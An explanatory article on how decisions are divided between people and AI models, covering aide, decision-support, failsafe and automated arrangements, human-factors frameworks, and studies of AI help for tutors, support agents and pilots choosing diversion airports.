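# Decision support and automated decision-making: how decisions are divided between people and AI models

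## Four ways to divide a decision between a person and a model

In decision support, a computer system informs a person's decision, for example with a risk score or a recommendation. In automated decision-making, the system's output takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Hospitals, lenders, child-welfare agencies and software companies now use AI models (programs that learn from data to predict, classify or write) in both ways and in others that fall between them. Two research fields study the results: human factors, which developed around aviation and industrial machinery, and human-computer interaction, which covers how people use computers more generally.

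A more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. People ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones, and warnings can come too late to use or so often that people stop reading them. Results therefore depend heavily on the arrangement, which is a fixed division of the decision between a person and a model. The arrangement sets who judges the case first, what the model outputs, when that output appears, and who makes the final decision.

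### One clerk, four arrangements

Suppose a clerk checks employees' expense claims against a company's travel policy. A thousand claims arrive each month, and fifty break the rules, for example because of a duplicate receipt or a hotel above the price limit. The company buys a model to help and can use it in four ways.

The model can be an aide, which supplies material for work the clerk leads but gives no verdict on the claim. For example, it converts a restaurant bill from yen, finds the policy paragraph on hotels, or drafts an email asking for a missing receipt.

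With decision support, the model gives a score, ranking or recommendation on the claim itself, such as "refuse: 80% likely to break the policy". The clerk reads it and decides.

In a failsafe, one party decides or acts, and the other steps in only when there are signs of a serious error. Here the clerk decides, and the model shows nothing unless the clerk approves a claim that looks badly wrong, perhaps because the company already paid the same receipt in March. An advisory failsafe can only warn, while an acting failsafe can block an action or take one itself, such as by holding the payment. A person can also be the failsafe for a model, but "failsafe" on its own means that the model catches the person's serious errors.

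The last possibility is an automated decision. The model approves or refuses, and the payment system carries out the result. People still write the policy and may look into complaints, but no clerk judges the individual claim. (European data-protection law has its own test for what counts as an automated decision.)

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the model outputs | When the output appears | Who has the last word |
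|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aide | The clerk | Facts, hints or drafts, with no verdict | During the work, often on request | The clerk |
| Decision support | The clerk or the model, depending on the design | A score, ranking or recommendation | Normally on every case | The clerk |
| Failsafe | The clerk | A warning or a block | Only on signs of a serious error | The clerk if the failsafe is advisory; the model, at least for the moment, if it is acting |
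| Automated decision | The model | A decision that takes effect | On every case | The model, unless an appeal reopens the case |

This is a working distinction for comparing cases, and there are others. *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar one, between AI that supports, augments or replaces human decisions. Its "support" category covers both information and suggestions, so it groups the currency converter with the "refuse" recommendation. These are very different for the clerk, because a wrong exchange rate is an error in one input, while a wrong recommendation is an error in the answer.

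Each arrangement also needs something different from the tool. An aide has to produce material the clerk can easily edit or ignore, because the clerk will often have information the model lacks. If correcting a drafted email takes longer than writing one, the aide has failed, even if its drafts are mostly right.

Decision support needs a recommendation with its uncertainty attached. A clerk who sees only "refuse" cannot tell whether the model's confidence is 55% or 99%, or which claims to check again. The percentages also have to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims the model marks as 80% likely to break the policy do break it.

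The designer of a failsafe must choose a trigger and a threshold. The trigger is the event that sets off the check, such as the clerk pressing "approve". The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a warning appears.

An automated decision needs a log and a route of appeal. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, compares detailed audit trails to the flight data recorders of civil aviation. He adds that after "flash crashes", in which high-frequency trading programs lose billions of dollars within minutes, market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. Appeals help the company choose which log entries to check, but the errors they reveal are mainly refusals of valid claims, because employees have no reason to complain when the model pays an invalid one. To find both kinds of error, someone has to check a sample of claims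 that nobody complained about.

### From lists to levels

Engineers were arguing about how to divide work between people and machines long before machine learning. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (edited by Fitts, 1951) presents the work of ten psychologists on the future of air traffic control. It contains two famous lists, one of things people do better than machines and one of things machines do better. Read literally, the lists imply that each function should go to whichever side performs it better.

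Morris Viteles, who wrote the foreword, expected readers to dispute the report's view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines", and that designers might therefore do well to give machines the main responsibility for monitoring. He thought research could settle the matter. The question still affects the choice between arrangements, because a failsafe has the model do the monitoring, while a person who supervises automated decisions is doing the job that the psychologists thought people do badly.

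The lists assign each function to either the person or the computer. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, instead sets out a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

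Decision support fits levels 2 to 5, and the automated decision fits levels 7 to 10. Level 6 is a failsafe with the person in the protective role. The scale has no obvious place for a model that checks the clerk's decision afterwards, because every level above the first starts from something the computer proposes or does. The aide is also hard to place. A tool that finds the right paragraph of the policy gives some help, which rules out level 1, but it offers no options to choose from.

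Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, solve the problem of the aide by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. An expense system might read receipts and compare them with the policy automatically, leave the decision to the clerk, and then send the payment automatically. That system has no clear level on a single scale, but it is easy to describe with a separate scale for each stage. In these terms, an aide heavily automates the early stages but does not automate the choice of action.

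According to the paper's abstract, automation also changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The Fitts lists tend to hide this. A clerk who receives recommendations, for example, now has to judge the recommender, which may call for different skills. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that existing models of types and levels of automation, like the paper's, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agreed that the field should move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems of real operating environments.

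### When the model should step in

Mixed initiative is a style of design in which either the user or the software can start an action. It addresses whether the software should act on a particular occasion, while levels and stages describe how much it does. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for this style and illustrates them with LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook.

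LookOut read each email that the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability and the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not work out a date, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. When a system is uncertain, Horvitz generally advises "doing less" but doing it correctly. This is good advice for an aide, because a roughly right starting point that the user can correct is often more useful than a precise wrong answer.

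The choice between acting and doing nothing comes from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Write B for how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user does want it, and C for how much worse it is to act when the user does not. Acting then pays whenever

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

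and the two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = C / (C + B).

The same formula sets the threshold for a failsafe, with p as the probability that a claim is bad. Suppose a needless warning wastes €1 of the clerk's time, and a warning on a bad claim saves €49 after the cost of dealing with it. Then p* is 1/50, and the model should warn about any claim with more than a 2% chance of being bad, even though a claim just above that threshold is almost 98% likely to be fine.

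This calculation is right for a single warning, but a clerk who has just dismissed thirty false ones may not read the next one properly. Horvitz's principles ask designers to take the user's attention into account. If each false warning also does €5 of damage by making the clerk less careful with later ones, C rises to €6 and the threshold to about 11%. This damage is harder to measure than the time a warning wastes, but a designer who counts only the time will set the threshold too low.

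### More automation, more control?

The ten levels imply that more automation always means less human control, an assumption Shneiderman thinks has done real harm. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for a lot of both. One of his examples is the surgical robot, a highly automated machine with which surgeons can make more precise incisions than they could by hand. He makes exceptions for actions too fast for anyone to intervene, such as the firing of an airbag, and for activities such as playing the piano, where the point is to do it oneself. He notes that even Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

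With two axes, a design can go wrong in two separate ways, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) labels over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's main example of too much automation is MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers left it out of the user manual, and the pilots weren't trained to switch to manual override. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple device could prevent. He mentions train-control systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast, which are acting failsafes, though he doesn't call them that.

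Shneiderman supports his case with examples rather than measurements, and "control" covers two things that a person can have separately. The finance manager who sets the expense limits has a great deal of control over an automated system without ever seeing a claim. The clerk who may veto any payment has formal control over single cases, but how useful the veto is depends on how much time the clerk has to review each one. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. A clerk with four seconds per claim is in much the same position and has little real control over the decision.

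### What two newer classifications add

Older frameworks mostly dealt with vehicles, control rooms and office software. Researchers have since run many experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025) sorted these experiments by the order of steps in each interaction. They selected 105 papers, published between 2013 and June 2023, from 3,770 search results and found 131 interaction sequences, in which seven patterns recurred.

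| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The model's answer appears together with the case | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person answers, then sees the model's answer and may revise | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | The person has to ask for an answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The model gives related information that does not answer the question directly | 16 |
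| User-guided adjustments | The person changes or corrects what the model works with or produces | 9 |
| Delegation | The person or the model can hand the decision to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The model asks for details, then gives an answer | 6 |

(One sequence can contain several patterns, so the counts add up to more than 131.)

The four-way distinction counts both AI-first and AI-follow assistance as decision support, but the order matters. In AI-first assistance, the model's answer comes with the case and can act as an anchor, pulling the person's judgement towards it. AI-follow assistance asks the person to judge first, which should weaken that pull, but people may then stick to their first judgement. Gomez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working in this order rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the model's answer differed. A clerk who has already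 typed "approve" may mainly look for reasons to dismiss a conflicting answer from the model.

The counts are a poor guide to how companies and hospitals use AI. More than half of the tasks in the review had non-expert participants, and in 39 of the 105 papers the researchers simulated the AI. Showing the AI's answer immediately is also the simplest way to run an experiment, and asking people for their own judgement first lets researchers measure how much the advice changed their answers.

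Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, examine the model's role in the conversation. They reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions made with large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and found 17 recurring roles, which they call archetypes. Some, such as predicting an outcome or applying a set of criteria, are familiar from older software. Others depend on the LLM's ability to use language. As a "counterargument", it makes the case for the next best option. As an "implicit reasoner", it raises relevant considerations but withholds the answer, which suits teaching. A "consensus generator" brings a group's views together, and the "minority opinion" role gives weight to a view the group might otherwise overlook. Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two roles.

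The four-way distinction covers only cases with one person and one model, and it doesn't separate models that support the person's view from models that challenge it. A system built to back up a clerk's first impression and one built to argue against it can both count as decision support.

Chappidi and colleagues also tested whether a model's role changes its answers. They assigned GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, different roles and gave it the same 100 radiology reports in each. The reports came from patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), half of whom had one. The researchers excluded every report containing the letters "embol" to remove cases where the text gave the answer away. Across roles, accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, and the share of real clots that the model detected ranged from 80% to 94%.

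The most telling result came from the "second opinion" role, in which the prompt included a doctor's verdict. The researchers ran every report twice, once with a prompt saying the doctor had found a clot and once with a prompt saying the doctor had not. The model agreed with the doctor both times on six of the 100 reports, and changing the verdict shifted its answers by a statistically significant amount. The effect was small, and the experiment tested only one older model with one wording of each prompt. No clinicians took part, so the experiment can't show what doctors would have done with the answers. But it does give designers a reason to be cautious about showing the model what the person has already concluded, because a second opinion is worth much less if it depends on the first.

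Neither classification has a category for the failsafe. Gomez and colleagues chose studies in which people knowingly engaged with the AI during the decision, and Chappidi and colleagues excluded systems meant to bypass human review. A model that shows nothing in 95 of 100 cases is hard to classify by type of interaction, because most cases involve no interaction.

### Reliance, error and alarm

An override is a person's decision against the model's output. A clerk who pays a claim after the model recommended refusal has overridden it, and may well have been right to. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, as when the clerk refuses a valid taxi fare because the model recommended refusal. Underreliance means rejecting the model's output when it is right, as when the clerk pays a duplicate receipt that the model had correctly marked. A manager cannot tell from a low override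 rate alone whether the model is excellent or the clerk has stopped thinking.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of output, without checking other evidence. For example, a clerk shows automation bias by approving a claim without opening the receipt because no warning appeared.

Designers have tried to counter overreliance with cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can use the model's advice. This can cause underreliance instead. Chappidi and colleagues cite a study in which people had to work out the answer from the model's hints, and the extra effort led a disproportionate number of them to disregard the advice entirely. Explanations don't reliably prevent overreliance either, since another study in their review found that explanations led users to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were.

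Most of these systems aim for complementarity, which means that the person and model together do better than either alone. If the clerk alone gets 90 claims in 100 right, the model alone gets 94, and the clerk with the model's advice gets 92, the advice has helped the clerk, but the model would have done better alone. Complementarity would require a joint score above 94. One way to seek it is referral, where the model settles high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a person. The model might pay every clear train ticket under €50 and send the odd-looking restaurant bills to the clerk.

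Three more numbers matter for any tool that raises warnings. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool catches. If the model flags 40 of the month's 50 bad claims, its sensitivity is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the tool wrongly flags. If the model flags 95 of the 950 sound claims, the rate is 10%. The positive predictive value, the only one of the three that the clerk sees directly, is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. Here, 40 of the 135 flagged claims are bad, so it is about 30%.

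Positive predictive value depends on how common the problems are. Suppose the company explains its travel policy better, and bad claims fall from 50 a month to five. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the model now flags four bad claims and about 100 sound ones, so its positive predictive value drops to around 4%. This is likely to cause alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings or approval requests when most of them need no response. After two dozen false warnings in a row, the clerk dismisses the next one without reading it, even though it may concern one of the four bad claims.

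## Live suggestions for school tutors

When a pupil makes a mistake in an online maths lesson, the tutor has to think of a useful reply quickly. An experienced teacher might ask how the pupil got the answer or try an easier version of the problem. Tutors at FEV Tutor, an American company that taught by text chat, often sent a stock phrase such as "Please try again" or gave the answer away. A Stanford University team built Tutor CoPilot to help tutors at these moments, and tested it in FEV's lessons (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Tutor CoPilot*).

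### What the tutor sees

The tutor's screen shows the maths problem, a shared whiteboard and a chat window. Tutor CoPilot adds a button and runs only when the tutor presses it. It then collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent chat messages, replaces the names with placeholders, and sends everything to OpenAI's GPT-4.

A few moments later the tutor gets three possible replies, each following a different teaching strategy. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new version, or open a menu with seven more strategies, such as giving a worked example or a similar problem. The pupil sees only the message the tutor sends. In the first small pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated the tutors, so the team sped up the software before the main trial.

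Without guidance, GPT-4 tends to reply much as an untrained tutor does. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Bridge to address this. The researchers gave experienced maths teachers real chats in which pupils had made mistakes and asked them to improve the tutor's replies. At weekly meetings, they asked the teachers what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. They identified three steps from these conversations. The teacher first judges the kind of error (a guess, a misreading, a careless slip), then picks a strategy, and then decides its purpose, such as hinting at the mistake or finding out what the pupil was thinking.

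Human raters compared GPT-4's replies with and without these steps. On their preference scale, its unguided replies scored 0.54. The score rose to 0.95 when the prompt included a teacher's three decisions, and to 1.02 when GPT-4 made the decisions itself before replying. The teachers' own replies scored 1.26. Randomly chosen decisions lowered GPT-4's score to 0.32, so a strategy that doesn't fit the pupil seems to be worse than none. This is a good reason to offer tutors a choice of strategies, since they know things about the lesson that aren't in ten chat messages.

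### The trial in FEV's lessons

The researchers randomly gave half of 900 tutors access to the tool. Between late March and mid-May 2024, 783 of the 900 tutors taught pupils from the partner school district in the southern United States. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) and had qualified for tutoring because they were behind in school. The platform matched them with whichever tutor was free, so a pupil could have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

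The main results concern the "exit ticket", a short test at the end of a lesson. Pupils must pass it without the tutor's help to move on to the next topic. The pass rate was 66% with tutors who had the tool and 62% with those without it.

That comparison includes every lesson by a tutor with access, but the tutors used the tool in only about 29% of them. If access made no difference in the other lessons, the effect in the lessons where they used it was about 4/0.29, or 14 percentage points. That assumption is a bit shaky, because tutors with access also had extra training and may have reused good questions from earlier suggestions without pressing the button again. If either improved the other lessons, 14 points is too high.

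The gains were larger for pupils of weaker tutors. For the third of tutors rated lowest by FEV, the pupils' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, matching the rate for top-rated tutors without the tool. For the least experienced third, it rose from 61% to 68%. However, the difference in gains between low-rated and high-rated tutors was not statistically significant.

The tool may have helped by changing what tutors wrote. In the chat logs, the odds that a message asked the pupil to explain their thinking were about 10% higher among tutors with access, and the odds that it gave generic encouragement ("That's a good try!") were about 10% lower. Pupils didn't rate these tutors or their lessons any differently.

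Passing a test at the end of a lesson also doesn't show that a pupil will know more maths at the end of the year. The researchers had planned to use year-end scores as their main outcome, but most pupils spent too little time with tutors who had the tool. The researchers found no significant effect on those scores.

Running GPT-4 for 429 tutors cost $1,420 over two months, or about $20 per tutor per year, while a coaching programme for teachers costs at least $4,800 per teacher per year. The $20 excludes the work of building the tool and the time tutors spent learning to use it. In interviews, tutors liked the clear explanations, but some complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's age and that they had to simplify them before sending. Bechtel (2025), who had worked on the project, says in *Jonathan Bechtel on AI tutoring (from my email)* that FEV had gone bankrupt by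 March 2025. A longer trial on the same platform is therefore unlikely.

### When the model writes first

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial in which the model had a much larger part in the same kind of lesson. The trial tested LearnLM, a Google model with extra training in teaching, on Eedi's maths platform. Eedi sets multiple-choice questions and links every wrong answer to a misconception. When a pupil chose a wrong answer, LearnLM received a prompt with the question, the answer and the likely misconception, along with instructions to help the pupil find the mistake through short questions without revealing the solution. LearnLM drafted every message, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it.

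The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint after a mistake and 74 to get a chat. For each chat, the platform then randomly chose between a tutor working alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if we include drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Pupils did about as well with LearnLM as with a tutor alone, and perhaps better on the next topic.

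| Share of pupils who... | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM, with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage on the next topic attracted most of the attention, but it is uncertain. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, according to the analysis) runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The "next topic" was the next short unit on the same day, so this result also gives little evidence about lasting knowledge.

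No pupil in the British trial talked to LearnLM unsupervised, and the tutors changed a quarter of what it wrote. The trial therefore can't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, which compares the two trials, takes the result as a sign that it can.

The two tools differ in who acts first. With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor decides whether to ask for help, chooses among several replies, and must act before any AI text reaches the pupil. In the British trial, the model first assessed each situation and produced a single reply, which the tutor could send with one click. That is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. A person still judges every message, so the decision isn't automated, but the tutor no longer leads the work as the word "aide" implies.

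The tutors' job changed accordingly, and much of what they still contributed was judging when to stop questioning a pupil. The largest group of edits, 44.3%, changed the pace of the conversation, typically because LearnLM kept asking a pupil to explain an answer the pupil had already got right. Another 19.5% changed the tone. Tutors also picked up ideas from the drafts. One said she had started asking pupils why they had chosen an answer, instead of trying to work out the misconception herself.

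The tutors could also handle more pupils at once, which 82.4% of them named as the tool's most useful feature. In a small simulation after the trial, with tutors playing the pupils, a supervised chat took longer than an ordinary one (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but a tutor could run 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. That raised the number of chats an hour from about 35 to 41 and cut the cost of each by 13.6%, to 86p. Less than half a penny of that pays for the model, and almost all the rest is the tutor's wages. Any large further saving would therefore have to come from tutors spending less time on each chat, which creates pressure to check the drafts less carefully or not at all.

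A second trial in 2026 kept human supervision. According to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), it compares ordinary Eedi materials, a human tutor, and two versions of a supervised AI tutor. One version has information only about the current question. The other also receives the pupil's past results and misconceptions, so it supplies some of the knowledge that human tutors brought to the first trial. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardised test. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the final size was 1,525 pupils in ten schools and results were due in summer 2026, though Eedi had apparently not published them by early December. The company has also announced an American trial for 2026–27, again with human supervision.

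Results for tutors that talk to students directly are mixed. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one study in which a little AI-powered practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils, and another in which an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) covers a study in which one tool had trouble giving good feedback. These studies involved different tools and students, so they don't show how LearnLM would do without a tutor. But they make it risky to assume that the 74.4% of drafts the tutors left unchanged would make a good lesson.

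### Do suggestions help novices most?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a second, much larger test of live suggestions, among 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. Unlike Tutor CoPilot, it made suggestions without being asked.

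On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. The model had probably learned good agents' habits from their successful chats, and its suggestions spread those habits to everyone else. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, which fits this explanation. This wasn't a randomised trial, but the pattern matches the one in Tutor CoPilot and is based on much more data.

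The pattern is similar for teachers who plan lessons with AI. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports on a randomised trial of Aila, a planning assistant, with 464 teachers in England. New teachers and those less sure of their subject were more likely to save time, while more experienced teachers often preferred to adapt plans they already had. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in schools, also concludes that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. However, the review found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers, so few independent studies support this conclusion.

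The British trial is a partial exception, because its tutors were experienced teachers and their pupils still did at least as well with LearnLM's drafts. Perhaps the drafts helped because typing good questions to several teenagers at once is hard even for an expert. Experts may also gain little from a model unless it has detailed information about the specific mistake, as LearnLM did from Eedi's list of misconceptions, rather than just the last ten messages.

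### Why tutoring suits an aide

A tutor can usually respond to a mistake in several good ways, even when the maths problem has only one right answer. A model that offers a choice of draft replies therefore suits this decision much better than one that gives a score or a recommendation.

The tutor's relationship with the pupil also matters, mainly during the session itself. FEV's pupils kept changing tutors, so those tutors had little personal history with them. The model's main weakness was in recognising whether a pupil was bored or annoyed at that moment, and the tutors in Britain made a large share of their edits to address this. Knowing a pupil from earlier lessons helped as well. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had already taught, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt contained nothing about past sessions.

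Poor suggestions are also easy to fix. When the British tutors changed a draft, the median edit affected only 59 characters. If a clumsy question gets through, the pupil's reply will often reveal the problem, and the tutor can correct it in the next message. An aide would be much less attractive if one bad message did permanent harm. Checking the drafts still takes time, as the longer supervised chats in the simulation show.

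An aide helps most where skill varies widely. FEV's lowest-rated tutors had a lot of room to improve, and a model that reproduces the habits of good teachers could give them ready-made questions during a lesson. The same tool would help a uniformly excellent staff much less, and people might reasonably choose not to use it.

### When a draft becomes the default

Tutors may start sending drafts without considering whether to change them. Editing a draft takes more effort than clicking send, and a tutor with three other pupils waiting has good reason to skip it. Tutors would then still formally approve each message but no longer decide what it says.

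The best evidence for the worry comes from the support agents. The top agents, who were best placed to notice a mediocre reply, followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that if the best agents write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the model will have less good material to learn from. A survey in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, provides weaker evidence for the same worry. About 77% of agents agreed that the suggestions made them faster, but only 64% agreed that the suggestions were good, so some valued the speed without being convinced of the quality.

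Tutors in the British trial approved 74.4% of drafts unchanged, but they may have read excellent drafts carefully or mediocre ones carelessly (approval rates for coding agents' requests raise the same problem). The trial's safety review doesn't show which happened. The LearnLM team reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but describes the review as covering the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count would leave out any error that a tutor had approved without noticing.

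There is decent evidence on the other side. The tutors caught small mistakes, such as a draft that misquoted a pupil's answer by a single digit, and they rewrote hundreds of messages to fix problems of pace and tone that a careless reader would have missed. FEV's tutors didn't use Tutor CoPilot in about 70% of lessons, and Wang and colleagues found that they varied a lot in how they adapted its suggestions. Teachers in the Aila trial used the tool less as the weeks went by. When technical faults cut off the support agents' assistant, the agents still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had evidently learned something from the suggestions, although a few outages can't rule out a loss of skill over years.

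Differences in people's ability explain part of the disagreement. Sending the draft by default does harm when the draft is worse than what the person would have written. The draft is usually better than what a new support agent would write, so even thoughtless copying can help the customer, but it is often slightly worse than what a top agent would write. Sending drafts by default could therefore explain both the large gains among novices and the small losses among experts, and a company that looks only at the average would miss the losses.

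Tutor CoPilot's button protects against this to some extent, because a tutor who already has a good reply in mind never sees a competing draft. But tutors who need help may not ask for it. When drafts appear every time, as with LearnLM, an employer could occasionally include a draft with a known flaw in a practice session and count how many tutors catch it. Neither tutoring trial did this, so nobody knows how closely the tutors were reading the drafts by the end of a busy hour.

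## Supporting pilots who must choose another airport

Airline pilots divert to another airport when bad weather, a technical failure or a medical emergency prevents them from reaching their planned destination. If they choose the wrong airport, they may not have enough fuel to choose again. Zelun Tony Zhang, a researcher in Munich, and several colleagues have studied two kinds of AI help for this decision. One tool recommends an airport, while the other points out problems at nearby airports and leaves the choice to the pilots.

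### What pilots have to weigh

Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight experienced pilots for *Resilience Through Appropriation*. The pilots said that choosing another airport involves weather, distance, fuel, runways, free parking spots, the political situation, the airline's own facilities and the passengers' onward journey. In some emergencies they also need very specific information, such as whether the airport's fire service can lay a carpet of foam and evacuate 180 people if the landing gear won't come down.

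The remaining fuel often limits how long pilots have to choose another airport, and a medical emergency can leave them even less time. While deciding, they also have to set a new course, talk to air traffic control, and gather data from charts, screens and small paper printouts. Many European airlines teach the FOR-DEC procedure, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash is a reminder to pause before deciding. When time is very short, though, pilots mostly check whether the first available airport is suitable.

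On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover in 2000, the landing gear didn't fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway.

A ranked list of airports seems like the obvious tool for this choice, because only a limited number are within reach, most of the facts about them are numbers, and a computer can score them all in a moment. A list that ranked Zagreb above Vienna might have prevented the crash.

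Zhang, Storath and their colleagues built a mock-up of such a list and another that showed what they called local hints. The hints marked problems, such as a storm on the route, without ranking the airports, and stayed on the screen throughout the flight. The ranked list is decision support. The hints are closer to an aide, although a red warning on an airport's wind speed already involves a small judgement.

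Seven of the eight pilots named readily available information as the most valuable help. They said they wouldn't trust a recommendation blindly, but didn't want to work out during an emergency whether to trust it. Earlier interviews by Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reported in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, also suggested that an unobtrusive aid would be more welcome than a ranking.

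In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) explains this as a difference in the direction of reasoning. Pilots who reason forward start from the situation and work towards an airport. A recommendation gives them an airport first, so they have to reason backward to check whether it fits the situation. That check is extra work, and it is hardest in the complicated cases where they most want help.

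### Four tools in a flight simulator

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot handled three emergencies alone in a simulated Airbus A320, with the tool on a tablet. Every version of the tool showed a map and a table of nearby airports. Eight pilots had only these, eight also had recommendations, eight had hints, and eight had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

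Two of the emergencies showed little about the tool's influence on the choice of airport. After an engine failure on the climb out of Geneva, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the tool recommended. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, 31 chose Casablanca, the tool's recommendation, including seven of the eight pilots with the plain table.

In the remaining scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The tool had no data on traffic, so it could not account for the other Hamburg-bound flights that would also be heading for Hanover. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered only the information in the table.

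| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and named traffic as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly did harm here. The increase in pilots who overlooked the traffic, compared with the plain table, was statistically significant even with only eight pilots in each group. The evidence that hints are better than recommendations is much weaker, because the gap between six pilots and four could easily be chance and the paper tested each version only against the plain table. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that the hints led to less overreliance, but these numbers are not strong enough to support that claim.

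The hints also caused a problem. Berlin was a good choice in this scenario, but the tool highlighted its slightly wet runways in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many of those who saw the red highlighting found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways perfectly safe.

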